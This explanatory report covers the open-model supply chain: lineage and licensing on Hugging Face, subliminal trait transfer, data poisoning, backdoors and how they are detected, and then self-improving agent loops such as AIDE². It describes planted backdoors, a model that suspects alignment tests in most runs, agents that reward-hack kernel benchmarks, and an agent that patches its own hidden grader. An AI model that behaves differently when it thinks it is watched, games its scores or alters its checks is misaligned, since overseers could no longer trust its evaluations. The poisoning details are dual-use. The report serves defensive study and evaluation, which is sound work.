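### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers share most open models on the website Hugging Face, which had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A publisher can name a model's parent there but doesn't have to, and nobody verifies the entry. More than 60% of models have no parent listed.

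Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the entries that do exist to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Of the base model's 18 children, 13 are quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two have children of their own.

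Records become less informative as models are derived from earlier ones. A child model's card, the document describing it, is on average about half as long as its parent's. The license changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs with recorded licenses, often from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms, because a developer can't remove a restriction just by listing a different license.

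Even a correct license label may not be enough. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on the work to include the license text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found both in only 3.2% of the 4,077 permissively labeled models they examined. Of the applications using models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice. Licenses written for AI models are followed even less often. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of the code repositories using models under these licenses met their obligations. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises developers to look up the licenses of a model's training data too, but that data is declared for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

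Most new language models built on open models now descend from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and counted the models that other developers derived from them. Qwen models accounted for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. These shares leave out models whose publishers did not name a parent model.

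*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that use of open models of all kinds became much less concentrated from early 2024. The two findings are compatible, because many publishers can each release a popular model built on the same base. In that case, counting publishers would overstate the number of independent models.

If 69% of new derivatives descend from Qwen, two picked at random would both descend from it about 48% of the time. They would share the same base model less often, since the Qwen3 series alone has 66 models. Models that share a base can have the same faults, and hidden traits can also pass more easily from one to another.

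### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a student on the rest and asked for its favorite animal. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The title quotes another student, which was trained on data that contained no violence but came from a teacher with harmful tendencies.

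The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same base model. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it generates, in a way that depends on its particular weights. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, which also gives it the preference for owls. Cloud's team also proved that when both models start with the same weights, a small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

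The theorem covers one tiny training step and doesn't show how much of a trait survives a full training run. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in open models when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for a model without that training. This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but a team testing with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that users would see.

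*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that traits can transfer between different base models when the training questions cover many subjects. This might help explain why the Apertus models, whose fine-tuning data was broad and came from unrelated models, sometimes name another company as their maker, but nobody has tested this. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge's hidden preference can reach a student through scores alone, though they detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes gains a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait can miss the transfer.

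Removing a trait usually requires knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid the need to know by fine-tuning one base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher. The teacher's trait should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the changes from learning each task should vary. Suppose that across four datasets the weights move by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in one direction, and by 9, 1, 5 and 5 in another. The second direction has the larger average, 5 compared with 1, but dividing each direction's average by its variance gives 200 for the first and about 0.6 for the second, so the method picks out the first.

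A researcher can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about. Doing this revealed the hidden animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss of ability. The calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The calculation also requires several varied datasets from the suspect teacher, which a team that downloads a finished student won't have.

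### How little poisoned data it takes

Hidden behavior can also enter through text that a model's developers collect from the web. An attacker can poison this text by adding documents meant to teach the model a backdoor, but controls only a tiny part of it. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more.

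In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

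The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. If the same holds for larger models, a developer can't dilute an attack by adding clean data. But the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. The experiments don't show how many documents a subtler backdoor would need in a model the size of today's best.

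Later training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. A team that fine-tunes an outside model on its own clean data therefore can't assume that this has removed a backdoor already in the model.

### Why weights are harder to verify than code

Programmers can usually specify what a function should do, but nobody has specified exactly how a language model should respond to everything a user might ask. A team also cannot verify the weights in separate parts, because the weights work together.

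Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 1.5 × 10<sup>51</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens. A backdoor might respond to only one phrase of three tokens. There are about 2.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> such phrases, so a tester choosing them at random would need nearly 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. At a million attempts a second, that would take more than 200 years. The tester would also have to recognize the response as wrong, which is easy for gibberish but much harder for a subtle security hole in generated code.

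### What no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical test, even one cleverer than random guessing. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company can secretly keep a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the amount requested by a few cents.

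They proved two versions of this result. One applies to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It covers the case where the bank can run the program but not look inside, and it assumes that digital signatures are secure, meaning that nobody can forge one without the secret key. Under these conditions, no efficient test can find even one input on which the program differs from an honest one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

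In the stronger version, the bank has the complete weights and the training data, but still no efficient test can tell the backdoored program from one without a backdoor, because the company tampered only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. These problems involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for the first method and hidden patterns in random networks for the second.

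Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the stronger result extends to other popular training methods, which would include those used to train Transformers. They showed that signature-type backdoors can survive further training, but did not show whether the stronger type can. A customer could prevent the stronger attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the company followed the agreed procedure, though this is much harder when the company also designs the procedure.

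Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models come from poisoned data, and the theorem doesn't cover them. For many of these, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labeled examples can teach a model to recognize a trigger, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. In these cases, an attacker can't use poisoned data to install a trigger that is too complicated to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this pattern.

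The defender still has to obtain those examples, and a team that doesn't know a backdoor exists has none. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko's result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggered inputs and want to know what else would set off the backdoor.

### Signatures and lineage records

Publishers can sign a model's weights much as they sign code, and in April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for doing so. Changing a single weight invalidates the signature. But a publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model, and outsiders have no affordable way to confirm that the weights came from the stated training data, as a reproducible build lets them confirm that a program came from its source code. They would have to repeat the whole training run,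 and the result might still differ slightly, because processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order.

Lineage tools can test a publisher's statement about a model's parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and compares these samples with 37 known base models. They tested it on 15 models with well-documented origins, checking each against eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true matches and found no false matches among the other 107 pairs. For a model merged using a published recipe, it recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

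These measurements are hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated models. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of Huawei's Pangu model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. People argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs of models, which fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that Pangu came from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

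A determined publisher can disguise weights well enough to fool such tools, and they can't detect distillation. Some methods that work out the order of descent, such as the one in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), also assume that no intermediate model is missing, which is often untrue of public collections. Few developers use technical checks anyway. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that developers judge a base model by its description and its publisher's reputation, and that 45% of those reusing models had trouble tracing a model because its creators hadn't documented the base.

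### Searching for backdoors

A team that can only send prompts to a model has the hardest task. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifts toward unusual content. Across six backdoored models and 20 starting prompts, this set off a backdoor in only 23 of 120 cases (19%), though repeating the same prompt did so in just one.

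Backdoors are easier to detect with access to a model's weights. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text freely, because models often memorize poisoned training examples and repeat parts of them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less effective on models trained to write insecure code, whose responses vary.

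Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. When backdoors are uncommon, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be real.

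The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. One of the 512 generated samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

Some methods inspect a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scanned two small models of roughly 360 million weights each for tokens that fine-tuning had affected unusually. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained models to evade the scan, as an attacker who knew about it might. In eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network but no longer ranked first overall.

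Detectors that score well on some kinds of backdoor often fail on new ones. BEAT, another detector, averaged 99.6% in its own paper on a measure where guessing gives 50%. It failed when *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on backdoors planted in a different part of the model. A clean result should therefore count as evidence only about the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on.

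### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that checks a model's internal activity for a particular pattern while the model responds. On models with deliberately planted backdoors, probes have detected when the model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on the same measure as BEAT. Researchers trained some of these probes on general examples unrelated to the trigger. A team could run such a probe while the model is in use and stop a suspicious response without knowing the trigger. However, these results come from a few models built for research, and a natural fault may not leave the same pattern.

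Recognizing a trigger is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features elsewhere in the model did stop the switch.

Interpretability can also help identify inherited traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait from the words that a student's LoRA update makes more likely, without access to the student's training data. This requires both the base model and the update, which is another reason to keep lineage records.

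### When a model suspects a test

Behavioral tests assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does during testing, which is less safe to assume when the model can recognize a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

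Suppose a team runs 500 such tests and sees no misbehavior. If the tests represent normal use, the team can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.6% of similar situations. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 20 runs are evidence about normal use. With 20 clean results, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

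The 480 discounted tests may still be informative, since the model might have behaved the same way without suspecting a test. To find out how informative they are, the team would have to compare the model's behavior with and without suspicion, but with suspicion in 96% of tests, it has few cases without it. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. For a tester, a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test is like one with a backdoor triggered by the absence of those signs, although nobody needs to have planted it.

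More realistic tests and records of what the model does in actual use both help. Checks on weights avoid the problem because the model isn't running.

### Whether to fine-tune, retrain or restrict

Fine-tuning an outside model makes sense when its history is well documented and a mistake would do limited damage. The team should be able to confirm the model's signature and which model it was built from, find the licenses, and identify any models that generated its training data or scored its answers during training. If one of those has the same base model, the team should test for inherited traits using the system prompts it will deploy. It has to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

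Fine-tuning is a poor way to remove a known backdoor. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that standard safety training left planted backdoors in place, especially in larger models. Methods designed for removal have since done better in tests, but none is guaranteed to work.

When a team has good evidence of a backdoor or a harmful inherited trait, the safer choice is to retrain from a version saved before the problem appeared. Developers usually save a model many times during training. If a fault persists once it appears, a team with 1,000 saved versions can find the first faulty one in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. This works only for faults the team can already recognize. If a distilled dataset caused the problem, the team can return to the version saved before training on that dataset and use a teacher with a different base model.

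Retraining from an earlier point takes more energy. Training the first Apertus generation from scratch took between four and five times as much energy as the main runs that built on it. If the original web text was poisoned, even the first generation's weights can't be trusted as a starting point, and the team has to find and remove the poisoned documents before training again. Retraining is therefore hard to justify based on one scanner alarm, particularly when most alarms are false.

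Restricting a model makes sense when it is useful but the team can't verify it well enough, for instance because its parent model is unknown or because it can distinguish most tests from real use. The team can deny it access to private data and the internet, require approval before it changes anything, or use it only where a sound test checks every output, as a proof checker does for proofs. Tests of ordinary code offer less protection, since a backdoored model could write a program that passes every test and still contains a security hole.

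## Running and judging an AI system that improves its own code

A model's weights are hard to inspect, but its harness is ordinary code that a coding agent can read and edit. Editing the harness requires no training, and developers can undo a change that fails. Several research groups have built agents that rewrite their own harness over many rounds. Some of these agents have clearly become better at their tasks. It is much less certain whether they have also become better at improving themselves, because finding out takes far more testing.

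### The loop

Most of these systems repeat the same five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the versions made so far.
2. Have an agent propose a rewrite of the parent's code, usually after reading earlier scores and records of failures.
3. Run the rewritten version on a set of tasks with a fixed budget.
4. Grade its work on data it could not see.
5. Keep the new version or discard it, then start again.

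The fixed budget matters because an agent can often score higher just by using more resources. The hidden data guards against an agent overfitting to the examples it can see.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule in 2003. His Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so current systems use test scores instead. A score only estimates how good a version is, so the loop may keep a bad rewrite that scored well by chance.

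### What counts as a recursive gain

An improvement is recursive only if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system that helped produce it. A rising score alone is not enough. Under Sunehag's formal definition, a larger improvement with the same work also counts, and the old system helped only if changing some part of it would have changed the result. Agents' results vary from run to run, so researchers also have to compare the two systems at the same reliability.

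Each improvement is measured from the level of the system that makes it. Suppose an agent that solves 40% of its tasks needs 50 proposals to produce a successor that solves 50%. If the successor then needs only 40 proposals to reach 60%, the gain is recursive, provided that ten points is a comparable step at both levels. If it needs 70 proposals, the gain is not recursive, even though the score has risen twice. The two improvements could still be an example of cumulative deepening, in which inherited work makes harder achievements possible.

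A longer series of gains has to use the same evaluator and the same way of counting work throughout. The series also has a limited length if every improvement is the same size. If an improvement takes 50 proposals at first and each generation needs at least one fewer than the last, the number can fall at most 49 times, because an improvement always takes at least one proposal. After that, the gains have to get larger or the system needs new information.

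### Eight days of AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites an AI research agent. The agent repeatedly edits a program to raise its score. AIDE² tested each version of the agent on machine-learning problems, programming-contest problems and the design of other agents' harnesses. The agent could see public scores while it worked, but AIDE² graded it on hidden data.

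Starting from a stripped-down version of Weco AI's agent, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the company's production agent, which people had developed over two years. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in one repeat run and four in another.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent chose among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. Every five steps, it also tried a different strategy on its best solution, in case the current one had stopped working. Its prompts included only a short summary of its history, so by the end of a run they were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's on two benchmarks. Part of that reduction only matched the human-built agent, but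 the final agent's prompts were shorter than that agent's too.

One addition, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which of the accumulated changes matter, so the agent is harder to maintain.

They then tested the agents from the seven-rewrite run on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. The table gives average scores, plus or minus one standard error. Higher scores are better.

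| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

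The final agent was better than the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. Its lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference could easily be due to chance. The weather result looks large but comes from three runs of a single task.

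The gains partly carried over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with a $20 budget per run, the small model Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting one. The starting harness was at a disadvantage in these longer tests because 48 of its runs ended early when a prompt exceeded the model's limit. On MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

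### Reward hacking and a repaired grader

An agent selected for its scores might learn to raise them without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by asking the agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They timed each new kernel by itself, then used it to train a neural network. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster alone but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or crashed there.

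The measured hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. Out of 38 cases, that is 12 for the final agent and 15 for the human-built one, a difference of only three. The measure also counts kernels that are fast alone but slow in use without any attempt to cheat, though a developer would want fewer of those too.

AIDE² never selected for this behavior, and the tests do not show which rewrites caused the change. One possible cause is an instruction, added to every coding prompt, reminding the model that its score will come from hidden data.

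Another change affected grading on one task, where the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single one failed. The agent added a patch to prevent this. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise a version's grade without making that version better at research. An agent that can patch its grader could also make illegitimate changes, so it is safer to keep the grading code where the agent cannot change it.

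### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

In the main run, the human-built agent wrote every proposal. The improved agents supplied the code to edit but did no editing themselves, so the rise in their grade doesn't show whether they are good at editing.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. Starting from the step-47 agent, they ran the loop three times with that agent making the proposals and three times with the human-built agent making them. Each run lasted 50 steps. The human-built agent had produced the step-47 agent, so the test compares a producer with its successor, as Sunehag's criterion requires.

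The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. Such a speedup would be a recursive gain, but the runs varied too much to establish it with only three per agent. The step-47 agent was neither clearly better nor clearly worse at producing further improvements.

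Detecting a modest gain would require a much larger test than the ignition test, which had about 150 proposals from each agent. If 5% of one agent's proposals led to an improvement and 7% of another's did, researchers would have to grade about 2,200 proposals from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

In AIDE², grading a candidate by running it on all its tasks also cost more than proposing it, so Weco AI used a strong model for the proposals and a cheap one for the candidates. Suppose a proposal costs $5 and grading it costs $95. A successor that halved the cost of proposals would reduce the total by only 2.5%. A large saving requires either a successor that needs fewer graded proposals or cheaper grading.

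### How selection misleads

Picking the candidate with the best of many noisy grades tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose 99 candidates are all exactly as good as their parent, and each grade has a standard error of 0.01. The best grade will be about 0.025 too high on average, because the largest of 99 random draws lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. With ten candidates, it would be about 0.015 too high. A longer search therefore tends to produce a higher top grade even when no candidate is better than the parent.

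Noise can also produce a run of apparent improvements. If 100 equally good agents each receive one noisy grade in turn, the expected number of new records after the first grade is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² accepted seven, two and four rewrites in its three runs, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the loop works. The size of the rise in score is more convincing, because luck alone could produce the typical rise of 0.075 only if the standard error were about 0.03. The final agent's lead of 0.029 over the human-built agent on the same tasks is less secure, because selection could explain most of it if the standard error were 0.01. The outside benchmarks are the best evidence because AIDE² did not use them to select versions.

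A version accepted because of a lucky score keeps that inflated score, so a better candidate may lose to it, and every later proposal starts from its code. Several rejected AIDE² proposals scored only 0.004 to 0.007 below the version they would have replaced, a gap too small to distinguish from noise.

The simplest protection is to test the winner again. The new grade did not influence the choice of winner, so on average it will equal the true value. Running every candidate four times would halve the standard error, but 99 candidates would then need 396 grades. Grading each candidate once and retesting only the ten best three more times would take 129. The score a team reports should then come from another fresh test, because the retests also influenced the choice.

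Hidden grades protect against a different error, which is accepting a proposal because of its public scores. About a quarter of the graded proposals that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current version on those scores.

A hidden test set becomes less reliable when a system uses it to choose among dozens of versions, because the system keeps versions that happen to score well on it. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that improves a harness that writes verifiers for agents' work. The loop uses separate data for proposing changes, choosing among them and testing the result. It rejects, without running, any proposed change that names a particular task or benchmark. Only four of 32 rounds produced a change worth keeping.

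Good outside tests are expensive too. Under the spending limits for AIDE², testing one agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2 costs up to $875. Testing all 100 versions could cost $87,500, so Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents.

### Keeping an archive of ancestors

AIDE² always edits the best version so far, so the search can get stuck if that version is a dead end. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of earlier agents and can return to any of them. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, so that it also builds on promising but neglected versions.

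*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's results on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that selection had exaggerated the improvement by about seven percentage points.

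Zhang and colleagues also tested a newer system of their own with and without an archive. Without one, each new version replaced its parent even if it was worse. When the system had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median score over five runs was 0.71 with the archive and 0 without it. When it had to write the scoring rules that train a simulated robot, the median was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. The comparison shows the danger of keeping no record at all, but not that an archive works better than always returning to the best version.

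### Judging a version by its descendants

The agent with the highest score isn't always the best parent. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by their family's success rate, which combines an agent's own results with those of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 60, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 40 of 60. A has the better score, but its family's success rate is 37% and B's is 64%, so the method will usually build on B. It chooses partly at random to give families with few results a chance.

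Pooling results across a family also gives a less noisy average, because a family has more task attempts than a single version. In the tests reported in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system had 200 attempts to divide among about 25 versions, an average of eight each. A success rate of 50% measured on eight tasks has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence the agent uses for each rewrite. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it attempts at two different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a chance failure, or show it how an agent from another family handled the same task.

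The Huxley and Mendel methods started from the same agent, which used a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 60 tasks from Polyglot, the agent's success rate rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley method and 93.2% with the Mendel method. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, it rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with Huxley and 78.3% with Mendel. The difference between the methods on SWE-bench is only three tasks, and the researchers had the resources for few independent runs.

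They then tested the harnesses developed on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repairs in larger projects. The starting harness solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Huxley harness 13.3% and the Mendel harness 26.7%. The Huxley harness therefore did slightly worse than the starting harness on SWE-bench Pro, despite having gained 27 points on the tasks used for selection.

### Sharing experience and transferring improvements

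An archive can preserve a useful discovery without spreading it, because each family of agents sees only its own history. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses two parents at a time and gives each the other's code changes and failure records as well as its own. The paper compares this system with a Darwin-style archive that produced the same number of agents using the same models. The system that shared histories scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the archive scored 56.7% and 68.3%.

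The reason seems to be that fewer discoveries went unused. Weng and colleagues identified nine important new tools that agents developed during the SWE-bench runs. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them and drew on 17 ancestors, while the archive's best agent had five and drew on nine ancestors. Other families in the archive had the four tools it lacked but never passed them on. Sharing also helped with repairs. When the researchers planted bugs in an agent's harness, fixing them took an average of 1.4 rounds with a healthy partner and five rounds alone.

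The absolute gains are harder to interpret because the system switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the rounds. The switch may explain part of the rise in the SWE-bench score from its initial 20.0%. The comparison with the archive is fairer because both switched models at the same stage.

Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000, or roughly $217 for each of the 60 agents. Most of the money went to evaluation. Quadrupling the number of tests would halve the noise but raise the cost of a run to around $50,000.

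Zhang and colleagues went further in *Hyperagents* by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure was fixed, and people had designed it for coding. An agent that became better at coding might also become better at editing itself, but there was no reason to expect the same of an agent that became better at reviewing papers. On full Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the original. They scored 0.710 in paper review and 0.372 in robotics, while the original's median score was 0 in both. When people adapted the original by hand to each field, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over these adapted versions was not statistically significant.

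Zhang and colleagues tested whether better improvement procedures carry over to a new task. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 rounds to build agents for grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred procedure produced a large gain, compared with a median gain of zero for the original procedure. Almost all the benefit came from the transferred procedure rather than the task-solving code that came with it.

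This result comes closest so far to a recursive gain, because the improved system achieved more with the same number of rounds. But the starting agent scored zero in mathematics because its answers were in the wrong format, so a procedure that had learned to fix formats could produce a big jump without any deeper skill. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

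### Improving without grades

Grading every version is very expensive, and the loop may not need all of it. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used no task grades in its search. Its agents read records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including what went wrong, and used them to revise their own tools and instructions. For example, an agent that had struggled to read a long file might write a tool for viewing part of it. Two families of agents developed side by side for ten generations and shared their records.

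The search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek models. One of the resulting harnesses solved 73 of the 89 tasks (82.0%) in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. That score tied with Codex, the best of nine harnesses in a public comparison using the same model and settings.

Yang and colleagues also compared SelfSearch with two searches that did use grades, based on ten SWE-bench tasks. With DeepSeek models, these searches cost $8.59 and $7.90, and their agents solved 81.8% and 86.4% of 110 other SWE-bench Verified tasks. Both SelfSearch agents solved 87.3%. Ten tasks give a very noisy grade, so the comparison shows that poor grades may not be worth paying for, but good grades could still be useful.

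Someone still has to test the final agents to find out whether they are any good. One of the two DeepSeek agents raised the success rate on SWE-bench Multilingual from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the other lowered it to 66.7%. Without test results, a team would not have known which to use.

The experiment also provides a small test of whether improving an agent makes it better at improving its own code. In one variation, the original agent made every edit, so the code improved but the agent editing it did not. On 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, letting each new agent do the editing raised the average success rate from 83.8% to 86.7% with DeepSeek models and from 74.6% to 76.2% with GPT models. These gains amount to only between two and four tasks.

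### Whether better verification means more improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals a system can use to judge whether it has improved. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, rank highest because they do not accept invalid work. Tests and other feedback from running a program, which can miss faults, rank second. Models trained or prompted to act as judges rank third, and a model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. Chen and colleagues observed that self-improvement tends to be strongest where the signal is most reliable, but they call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law."

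*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked each field by how people verify work in it, from running a test to asking an expert. Of the 55 loops, 53 were in fields that relied on tests, simulation or reproducing a known result. Fields where work is harder to verify had fewer loops, with a correlation of −0.75, or −0.67 after allowing for how much models already knew about each field. Models do about as well on exam questions in economics, history and philosophy as in some fields with many loops, but practical work in these three subjects has no automatic test.

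This count shows where researchers have built self-improvement loops, not how much the loops improve. It would look the same if self-improvement worked equally well in every field and researchers preferred fields where grading takes few resources.

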